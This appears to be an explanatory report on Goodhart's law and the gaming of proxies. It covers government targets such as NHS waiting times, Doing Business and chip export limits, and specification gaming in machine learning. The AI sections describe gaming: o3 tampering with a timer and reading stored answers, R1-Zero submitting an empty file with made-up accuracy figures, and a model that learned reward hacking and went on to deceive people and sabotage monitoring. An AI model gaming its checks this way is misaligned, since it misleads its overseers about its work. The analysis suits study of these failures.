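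The figures can't separate the effect of the Wellbeing Budgets from the effects of tax credits, rents, inflation and the pandemic. But numerical targets let critics challenge a government on its results, which they can't do if it defines its objective as whatever it already plans to do. When the hardship figures came out in February 2026, campaigners and the Children's Commissioner could point to 47,500 more children in hardship than in 2022, and the minister responsible had to answer them.

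### The UN's search for measures beyond GDP

While New Zealand was dropping its requirements, the United Nations was working on an international version. In 2024 its members asked for indicators to complement GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. *Counting What Counts*, which the group published in May 2026, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, about half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They cover current wellbeing, equity and inclusion, sustainability and resilience, and basic principles such as peace and human rights.

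Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain already tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own. The United Nations received more than 160 submissions for a paper it circulated in September. In November it began a new round of talks that should lead to a General Assembly resolution.

Its members still disagree about whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. This is an old argument about weights. An index has to set how much a year of life counts against cleaner air or a higher income, and a country that objects to the weights will object to its score. A dashboard avoids this dispute but can't choose between two policies when each does better on some indicators. The same problem arises with the five households, where total income, log income and the poorest household's income each have a different winner. With 31 indicators, a minister can usually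 find a few that favour a policy he or she already prefers.

### Will states still need their citizens?

Governments look after their citizens to some extent even without a welfare target. One explanation is that they value people's welfare or fear losing elections, and another is that they need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need matters more than we tend to notice, and that AI could remove it.

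Kulveit and colleagues think that much of what we usually credit to elections comes from states' need for their citizens, mainly for work, taxes and military service. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

AI could weaken a government's financial reason to fund schools. Suppose that a euro spent on schools raises pupils' later wages by €4, and that the state takes 30% of wages in tax. The treasury gets back €1.20, so even a government that cared nothing about the pupils would fund the schools. Now suppose that AI does most jobs and the same euro raises wages by only €1. The treasury gets back 30 cents and the pupils keep 70, so the government will fund the schools only if it values a euro of its citizens' income at least as much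 as a euro of its own.

Today's education budgets are weak evidence of how much a government cares about its citizens, because a purely self-interested government would have reason to spend the same. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would change this, and self-interest would no longer justify the same spending.

They compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their people. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. It could also use AI for surveillance and policing, which would weaken protest and leave fewer officials able to refuse an order. Redistribution alone doesn't solve this. It would keep people fed, but they would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. The growth-first plan for the five households has this weakness, since four of them rely on a transfer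 the government could stop.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens (units of text) that AI models process, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have high average incomes and generous public services. The main thing their citizens lack is a say in government. Both countries would score fairly well on a welfare function that counts only income, but much worse on one that includes political freedom. Norway also complicates the comparison with oil states, because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil and remained one.

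*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that governments may lose payroll tax revenue as AI replaces workers, because AI systems don't pay tax on their work. A token tax could replace that revenue. But the more a state relies on it, the less it needs working citizens, which is the condition that worries Kulveit and colleagues and that the tax is supposed to address.

Some critics doubt that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike, or vote for parties that restrict AI, and past technologies have met similar resistance. Jedlička concludes that the future will probably have more conflict and turning points than a smooth decline would. Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think that companies would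 use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. They may be right about that pressure, but their claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible is harder to accept because it requires resistance to fail almost everywhere.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a simpler objection, that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Pensions are evidence for this, since rich democracies spend large sums on retired people, who no longer work or serve in the army but do vote. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners paid taxes earlier and have working children who expect the same treatment. If most people stopped working, few would be in the position of those children. Kulveit and colleagues also think elections could continue while officials rely on AI systems for advice, drafting and enforcement that voters can't follow.

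The argument depends on people's work losing most of its value, which is uncertain. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income falls during automation, then recovers to between about 40% and 67% in the mature economy, depending on how many new tasks appear for people. It is unclear whether people would do those tasks better or more cheaply than AI. Kulveit and colleagues suspect they would not, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete in nearly all mental work. In the simulation, output is also somewhat lower when workers get a larger share, because less of the economy's income is saved. A government that maximized GDP would therefore have a reason to prefer an economy in which workers get a smaller share and it depends less on its citizens.

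Governments could watch for this without deciding who is right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as well as labour's. Finance ministries also know what share of their revenue comes from taxes on work, and could publish it next to the AI adoption rate at almost no cost.

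## How specification gaming works in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can study the gap between a proxy and its aim more closely than political scientists can, because they write the reward themselves, run a system against it thousands of times and see where the score fails to reflect the aim.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps. The system acts according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A program then calculates a reward, a number meant to score the result. Finally, an update changes the policy so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely.

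The designer's purpose affects training only through the reward. If two behaviours receive the same reward, the update treats them alike, even if one is useless.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what became the classic example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

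A simplified version shows how such a trick can become the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose that finishing the race earns 10 points and circling earns 12, and that the untrained policy circles in only 1% of its runs. Each update multiplies the probability of a behaviour by *e* to the power of 0.1 times its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of circling against finishing by *e*^0.2, or 1.22. The odds start at 1 to 99, are even after 23 updates and reach 99 to 1 after 46. If the agent had never tried the lagoon, training could not have reinforced circling there, and the same reward would have looked well designed.

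Designers often add small rewards along the way because an untrained agent that steers at random seldom reaches the finish. DeepMind (2020) points out that these extra rewards can change which strategy is best. The best strategy stays the same if each extra reward equals the change in some measure of progress. A boat that circled back to the same spot would then lose whatever it had gained on the way out.

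The rewards used to train chatbots are harder to inspect, because they often come from a second model that has learned to score answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such scorer, which OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The scorer gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them constantly, and OpenAI used some of those answers to train later models.

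### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

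| Form | Why the proxy and the aim separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is noisy | A basketball team that picks players by height alone ends up with some tall, bad players |
| Extremal | The link breaks at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in storms beyond its design limit, so its readings stop predicting the damage |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not move the aim | A teacher raises pupils' marks, and the pupils know no more than before |
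| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure | Officials pay for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect the money |

The basketball team example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant, who call the cobra story "supposed".

The regressional form is the mildest, but it affects every imperfect proxy. If a test score is ability plus random error, and the two vary equally, candidates who score 10 points above the mean are on average only 5 points above it in ability. Choosing by score still helps, but the expected gain in ability is half the gain in score.

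El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are fairly common, the options with the very highest scores got them mostly because of the gap.

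A language model can produce the causal form without any deception. Better answers may tend to be longer because they contain more information, so a scorer learns to favour length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that training against this scorer then produces longer answers that are no better.

The boat example fits the extremal form best. Ordinary players hit targets as they race around the course, and the lagoon strategy is far from how they normally play. Finding that strategy takes heavy optimization pressure, which is how hard and how long a system searches for ways to raise a score. A proxy that works under light pressure can therefore fail under heavy pressure, even though neither the proxy nor the aim has changed.

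### When the proxy leaves something out

This can happen gradually in the imaginary hospital. Its ten nurses can split their shifts, so that *a* of them work at the entrance and *b* on the wards, with *a* + *b* = 10. The true value is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), so each additional nurse adds less value at either place. The manager's proxy counts only *a*.

| Nurses at the entrance (*a*), which is also the proxy | Nurses on the wards (*b*) | True value |
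|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | About 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A manager who starts with two nurses at the entrance and checks patients' health after every move would see it improve each time until *a* reaches 5. Those improvements are good evidence for the proxy, but they stop at that point. At *a* = 8, the proxy is four times its starting value and patients are no healthier than at the start. The last step in the table raises the proxy by less than 1% and lowers the true value by about five times as much as the first step raised it.

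Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and a machine keeps raising a score that counts only some of them. If the machine's search settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could still raise the score by trading away some of an omitted feature for more of one that counts.

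That alone may not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their main result adds conditions under which the person's total value eventually falls below any given level, no matter which features the proxy includes or how the machine searches. Each condition has a counterpart in the hospital.

The result holds only if the features compete for something limited. If money for entrance nurses came from a separate budget, the wards would keep their eight nurses and every addition at the entrance would help. The trade-off must also get worse the further it goes, because of diminishing returns or rising costs. If true value were *a* + *b*, it would be 10 wherever the nurses worked. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. A legal minimum of four nurses on the wards would stop *a* at 6, where true value is 3.18, close to the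 best possible. Finally, the result assumes that nobody revises the proxy along the way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the system is scored only on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the total is 16. Shifting attention evenly towards the measured pair raises the total to 20, when all four stand at 5. Shifting it further lowers the total to about 14, when diversity and wellbeing reach zero, which leaves the designers worse off than if they had never optimized.

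### How rarely a proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. An unhackable proxy is safe in the sense that raising it never lowers the true reward, though it may miss some improvements.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. If the owner rewards it equally for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe. A higher score then means the robot has cleaned at least one more of those two rooms, which at least makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty.

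Whether a payment is safe also depends on small differences in value. Suppose the owner pays the same for every room, but the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. Cleaning any two rooms is then worth more than cleaning one, so paying by the room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom, but the owner still pays more for those two rooms, so the payment becomes hackable.

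Even the safe proxy for two rooms fails once the robot can vary how often it cleans each room. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, scores 1 on the proxy and provides 1 unit of true value. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but provides 1.9 units of true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy reward can be gamed. When a system can choose among all policies, including those that sometimes act at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it ranks them all as equal and so gives no guidance. The same is true when the system can choose only among policies that already score close to the maximum.

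If the system can choose only from a fixed, finite list of policies, a safe and useful proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, which requires at least three sufficiently different policies. With only two, any proxy that doesn't rank them equally ranks them either correctly or backwards. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for systems that plan with an imperfect model of how the world works, and finds no guarantee for finite lists in that case.

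A hackable proxy makes gaming possible but not necessarily likely. The definition also counts strange policies that score badly on the proxy but do a lot of good, which a system is unlikely to find while raising its score. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They admit that their definition is arguably too strict and leave it to experiments to show how often gaming occurs. In one earlier experiment they cite, researchers deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and gaming appeared in five.

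### What recent AI systems do

The 2022 work on scorers that favour length left out adversarial gaming because its models were too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose. Newer models can do so. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, describes a task in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had to write a fast program. The test compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for that answer and disabled part of the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

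Such behaviour occurred in 0.7% of runs on METR's broad collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on its set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually occurred in every run. The model could read the whole scoring program for the research tasks, which probably suggested cheating and made it easier, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR found cases by examining suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates are probably higher.

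The boat had no idea what a race was for. With o3, misunderstanding explains much less. When METR showed it one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it consistently answered yes. METR also added various instructions to one task and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to game the score:

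| Instruction added | Responses with such a plan, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 14 |

Twenty responses are too few to rank the instructions, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. METR acknowledges that o3 might behave differently if it were convinced the stakes were real. People who tried METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but they almost never cheated in this way. METR knows of one case, though a few people started their timers late.

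Newer studies test whether training itself causes specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. In another, it has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the grader checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. A model games the first by recording an invalid sale and the second by inventing a summary.

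One comparison covered four pairs of models, in which developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All of the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so the effect was largest in settings similar to their training. Some of the increase may come from greater skill rather than a greater inclination to game, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to be able to game it.

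*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could complete honestly, and found that they gamed between 0% and 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from examples, gamed 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was built on the same base but had learned by reinforcement, gamed 13.9%. Other parts of their training differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its work, saw that the program never opened the prediction model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with made-up accuracy figures.

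How often models game their tasks depends on opportunity as well as training. When Thaman closed off loopholes, for instance by removing files that contained the answers, gaming fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a model with an observed rate of 0% could have a true rate of a few percent. Models that almost never gamed the standard tasks gamed harder ones more often.

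Studies disagree about whether more capable models game more. Among those from 2025 and 2026 that Rogero collects, one found less gaming in more capable models and two found more, each with an exception for one company's models. More capable models do use more elaborate methods. Gaming also makes their scores harder to interpret. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding test. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

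Learning to game training tasks can make a model misbehave in other ways. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to do this also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

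## How government targets have been gamed

A researcher who suspects an AI system of gaming its reward can read the reward function and usually the system's transcripts. Officials and companies rarely leave such a clear record, so a gamed target can look much like a policy that failed for ordinary reasons. To call a case gaming, we need evidence that people changed their behaviour because of the measure and that the measured gain exceeded the real one, so a wrong forecast or an expensive failure isn't enough by itself.

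### Monetary targets and social indicators

Goodhart's law began as a remark about targets for the money supply. Central banks started to set these targets in the early 1970s, hoping to control inflation. Statisticians can count money in several ways, for example with or without savings deposits, and each country tended to choose the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures seemed to have held up worst. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, pointed this out at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July. In his own account, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, not theory.

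Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The oil shock, high inflation and a property crash would probably have disturbed the old relationships anyway. The measures chosen as targets fared worst, which suggests that targeting also had an effect, but this could happen even if nobody reacted to the targets. If a central bank compares several measures and picks the one with the steadiest record, part of that record is probably luck, and the measure will tend to be less steady afterward. This would be the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

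Goodhart has a different explanation, which is that people change their behaviour once an authority tries to control them through a number. He adds that authorities want to show that they have met their targets, so they may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about social statistics. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he argued that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before Goodhart's remark.

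One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes the police solve. Officers under pressure to raise it could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the case. Burglars caught in the act could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed many of them confessed to crimes they had not committed. Unlike delayed recording, false confessions also affect who goes to prison and for how long.

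Campbell found the same problem in Soviet industry. Factories with a target for the weight of nails made the largest ones, and factories with a target for the number made the smallest. He admitted his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His comparison of vote counts and census figures in Chicago is closer to a test. Officials took elaborate precautions to keep the vote counts honest and very few for the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of census figures until recently.

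### Chinese firms and their research budgets

Governments that want more innovation often reward companies for spending on research and development. China's InnoCom programme gives qualifying high-tech firms a profit tax rate of 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research, set from 2008 at 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan. The government wants firms to do real research, but the spending requirement is based on what they report as research.

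Suppose a large firm has sales of 300 million yuan and spends 6.6 million, or 2.2% of its sales, on research. To reach 3%, it can spend another 2.4 million on research or relabel some of its office expenses as research.

| Millions of yuan | Real research | Reported research | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6.6 | 6.6 | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Do more research | 9 | 9 | 27.6 | 4.1 | 23.5 |
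| Relabel expenses | 6.6 | 9 | 30 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

Both responses pay, but relabelling pays more unless the firm expects to profit from the research or fears an audit.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending at or just above the minimum that qualified firms of their size for a tax cut, but they did not cluster at the minimums for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low taxes before 2008, began to cluster only after the government abolished that privilege. Firms were clearly responding to the threshold.

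Appearing at the threshold doesn't show that a firm cheated, since a firm that does just enough real research would also appear there. But Chinese accounting rules place research within administrative expenses, so firms that relabel other expenses as research should report unusually low administrative expenses outside research. Among large firms, these other expenses dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research the firms needed to report. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms also understated their sales, which third parties report for tax purposes.

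Some of the drop may be legitimate, because firms may have moved money from administration to research or begun to record research they had overlooked. Firms at the threshold may also differ from others in unrecorded ways. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how firms choose between research and relabelling, and estimated that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research. They also estimated that doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity by 9%.

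In 2008, before these data begin, the government tried to make cheating harder by moving certification from local science offices to the science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax authority, which ran it jointly. Relabelling continued under the new system. In 2016 the government lowered the minimum for the smallest firms to 5% but kept the thresholds and the tax cut.

Keeping the programme may have been reasonable, because most of the reported research was real. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when firms can easily relabel expenses as research, a threshold can produce more research for the money than an ordinary tax credit, because inspectors have fewer firms to watch. But the reported figures overstated Chinese research and made each yuan of real research look less productive than it was.

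### Waiting times in the English health service

England provides the best-documented case of gaming by public bodies. In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing yearly star ratings for National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulance services and other parts of the service. Each trust received one rating based on about 50 targets and indicators, including a small set of key targets. Managers of poorly rated trusts could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production planning.

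Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

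Inspectors, auditors and doctors also found that some trusts were meeting the targets in ways that didn't help patients:

| Target | What some trusts did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Changed response times to under eight minutes | Inspectors found signs of this in a third of ambulance trusts |
| Limit time in emergency departments to four hours | Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time | Inspectors described the practice |
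| Find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | Inspectors described the practice at a trust |
| Limit waits for a first appointment and for planned admission | Wrongly adjusted their waiting lists | National auditors found nine trusts, with almost 6,000 patient records affected |

Keeping patients in ambulances is much like the imaginary hospital's trick of meeting its target by starting the clock late. The evidence of gaming by ambulance trusts came from the distribution of response times. The number of calls should fall gradually as the response time gets longer, but in some trusts it jumped just before eight minutes, and very few calls took slightly longer.

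According to official figures, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004/05, while only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital didn't have to falsify anything, because it could meet the target by neglecting care that the government didn't measure.

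Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government did not systematically audit the data. A later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), answers part of that question for planned operations by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, after which Scotland chose not to adopt the English system. If waits fell more in England than in Scotland, the targets are a likely cause.

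Targets for hospital waiting times in England cut the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by considerably more. Propper and colleagues found no apparent reduction in emergency care, no evidence that hospitals treated patients in the wrong order to meet targets, and no fall in the quality of care. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, the same team also found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland, in both published and unpublished data, though the results differed between the two. Waits in England also fell relative to Wales, where hospitals that missed a target seemed to get extra money.

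Propper and colleagues found some manipulation. Hospitals kept an active list of patients who were ready for surgery and a deferred list of those who were not, and only the active list counted towards the target. After the targets arrived, hospitals suspended or removed more patients from the active list. This didn't seem to harm patients on the measures of quality the researchers examined.

Propper and colleagues studied planned operations, while the strongest evidence of altered times comes from ambulances, so their findings are compatible with those of Bevan and Hood. National averages can also improve while eye patients at a single hospital go blind. The targets probably shortened waits by a worthwhile amount, but a significant minority of trusts gamed them, ranging from 7% to 33% in the audits and inspections that Bevan and Hood cite.

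The government kept the targets and made them stricter. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital care fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, published by the Office of Health Economics. By 2006 the government planned to abolish the star ratings, but it had also made a regulator with no staff based in the trusts responsible for auditing the data. Bevan and Hood expected the change in auditing to make gaming harder to discover.

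### The Doing Business ranking

From 2003 the World Bank published a yearly report, *Doing Business*, which scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The report was meant to improve regulation, but many governments treated the ranking as a goal in itself. Some wrote reforms with its indicators in mind, but the best-documented manipulation took place inside the World Bank.

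In June 2020 World Bank staff internally reported problems with the data in two editions of *Doing Business*. The bank paused the next report, reviewed five years of data and published corrections for four countries, according to its *Statement December 16, 2020* (World Bank, 2020). It then hired a law firm to find out how the errors had arisen. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

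China was about to fall to 85th place in a World Bank ranking. According to excerpts in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first tried to raise its position in other ways, for example by including data for Hong Kong. They then changed three indicators, which covered starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. The published ranking put China 78th, the same as the year before.

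The investigators concluded that senior leaders, including Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, had pressured its economists. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation* explains that the leaders were trying to win China's support for an increase in the bank's funding at the time. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. The evidence that someone improperly changed the data is therefore stronger than the evidence about who was responsible.

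In Azerbaijan's case, according to the investigators' account in NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*, Simeon Djankov, one of the founders of *Doing Business*, overruled his team and told it not to recognise three of the country's reforms. Manipulating a ranking can therefore also hurt a country that has made reforms that the indicators reward.

In September 2021, the World Bank announced that it would discontinue its *Doing Business* report. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the bank's Independent Evaluation Group, records that management promised a new approach to assessing business conditions. The replacement report, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024.

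### Chips designed to fit an export limit

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow the country's development of powerful AI, especially for military use. The government can't observe how buyers will eventually use a chip, so it relied on technical proxies. Exporters generally needed a licence for chips that exceeded both a limit on computing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips.

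Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the computing performance of the banned A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800, a modified version of the more powerful H100, followed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips. The slower connections were an inconvenience that engineers could partly work around.

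In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about data exchange and tightened the limits on computing. The new rules scored each chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and also considered performance relative to its size. For a chip like those Nvidia wanted to sell, the relevant limit was a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), or 1.3% below the limit.

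The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's score, so the tighter rule did reduce what China could buy. But the H20's memory was faster than the standard H100's. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was better at running models than its score suggests. The score was a fairly good proxy for a chip's usefulness in training but a worse one for running models, which companies use a growing share of their computing power to do.

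Nvidia's chips for China count as gaming of the proxy, because Nvidia designed them around US export limits and the government treated the first redesigns as a loophole. But Nvidia broke no rule by selling them, and its customers knew what they were buying. A limit also implies that products below it are acceptable, and the US government had an interest in letting American firms keep some of their Chinese sales. The effect on Chinese AI is harder to measure, because without these chips Chinese firms might have bought more domestic ones, smuggled more, or rented computing power abroad.

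American policy later changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. That summer the government agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, for a 25% share. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed.

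The changes to the chip export limits in 2023 and early 2025 look like attempts to fix a flawed proxy. The later changes are better explained by a shift in the government's goals or beliefs. It let companies sell much better chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, as if it now gave less weight to China's gain, though it may instead believe that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Someone looking only at the limits might mistake this change of policy for another loophole.

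### Computing centres without customers

Chinese local governments announced hundreds of AI computing centres in 2023 and 2024. National policy encouraged the centres, and a province or city could report the capacity it had built as progress in AI. That capacity was meant for companies and researchers to use, but in 2025 Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of new computing capacity was unused, and analysts described centres running at 20 to 30% of capacity. These are rough, unaudited estimates that don't cover every centre.

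If a city installs 1,000 units of capacity and customers use 200, the reported figure is five times the useful one. But that gap alone doesn't prove gaming, because an investor with no political motive could have made the same mistakes. Local officials had to plan before they knew what customers would want. Many centres were better suited to training models than to running them, and demand then shifted towards running them. Some centres were in remote regions with cheap electricity but slow connections to users. Some operators lacked the technical skill to make thousands of chips work together.

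Some features point towards gaming. Officials benefit from new projects during their term, while the lack of customers becomes obvious later. Some developers also reportedly wanted the subsidised land, electricity or loans more than they wanted to sell computing power. In those cases, developers would have met the measure by building a centre, and been rewarded without the use that justified the reward. To establish how common this was, we would need planning documents, or evidence that cities whose officials stood to gain most from new capacity built more than local demand justified.

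The central government responded in 2025 by reviewing projects, tightening approval and planning a network through which operators could sell spare capacity. A shared network makes most sense if the capacity is useful but in the wrong place. If the centres fill up as demand grows, the main mistake was building them too early. If obsolete chips remain unused, they were a waste whether or not anyone gamed the target.

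### Twenty-six minutes a day

In June 2025 the British government published the results of a trial in which about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a 225-day year, that comes to about 13 working days per person, and ministers presented the figure as evidence of what AI could do for the state.

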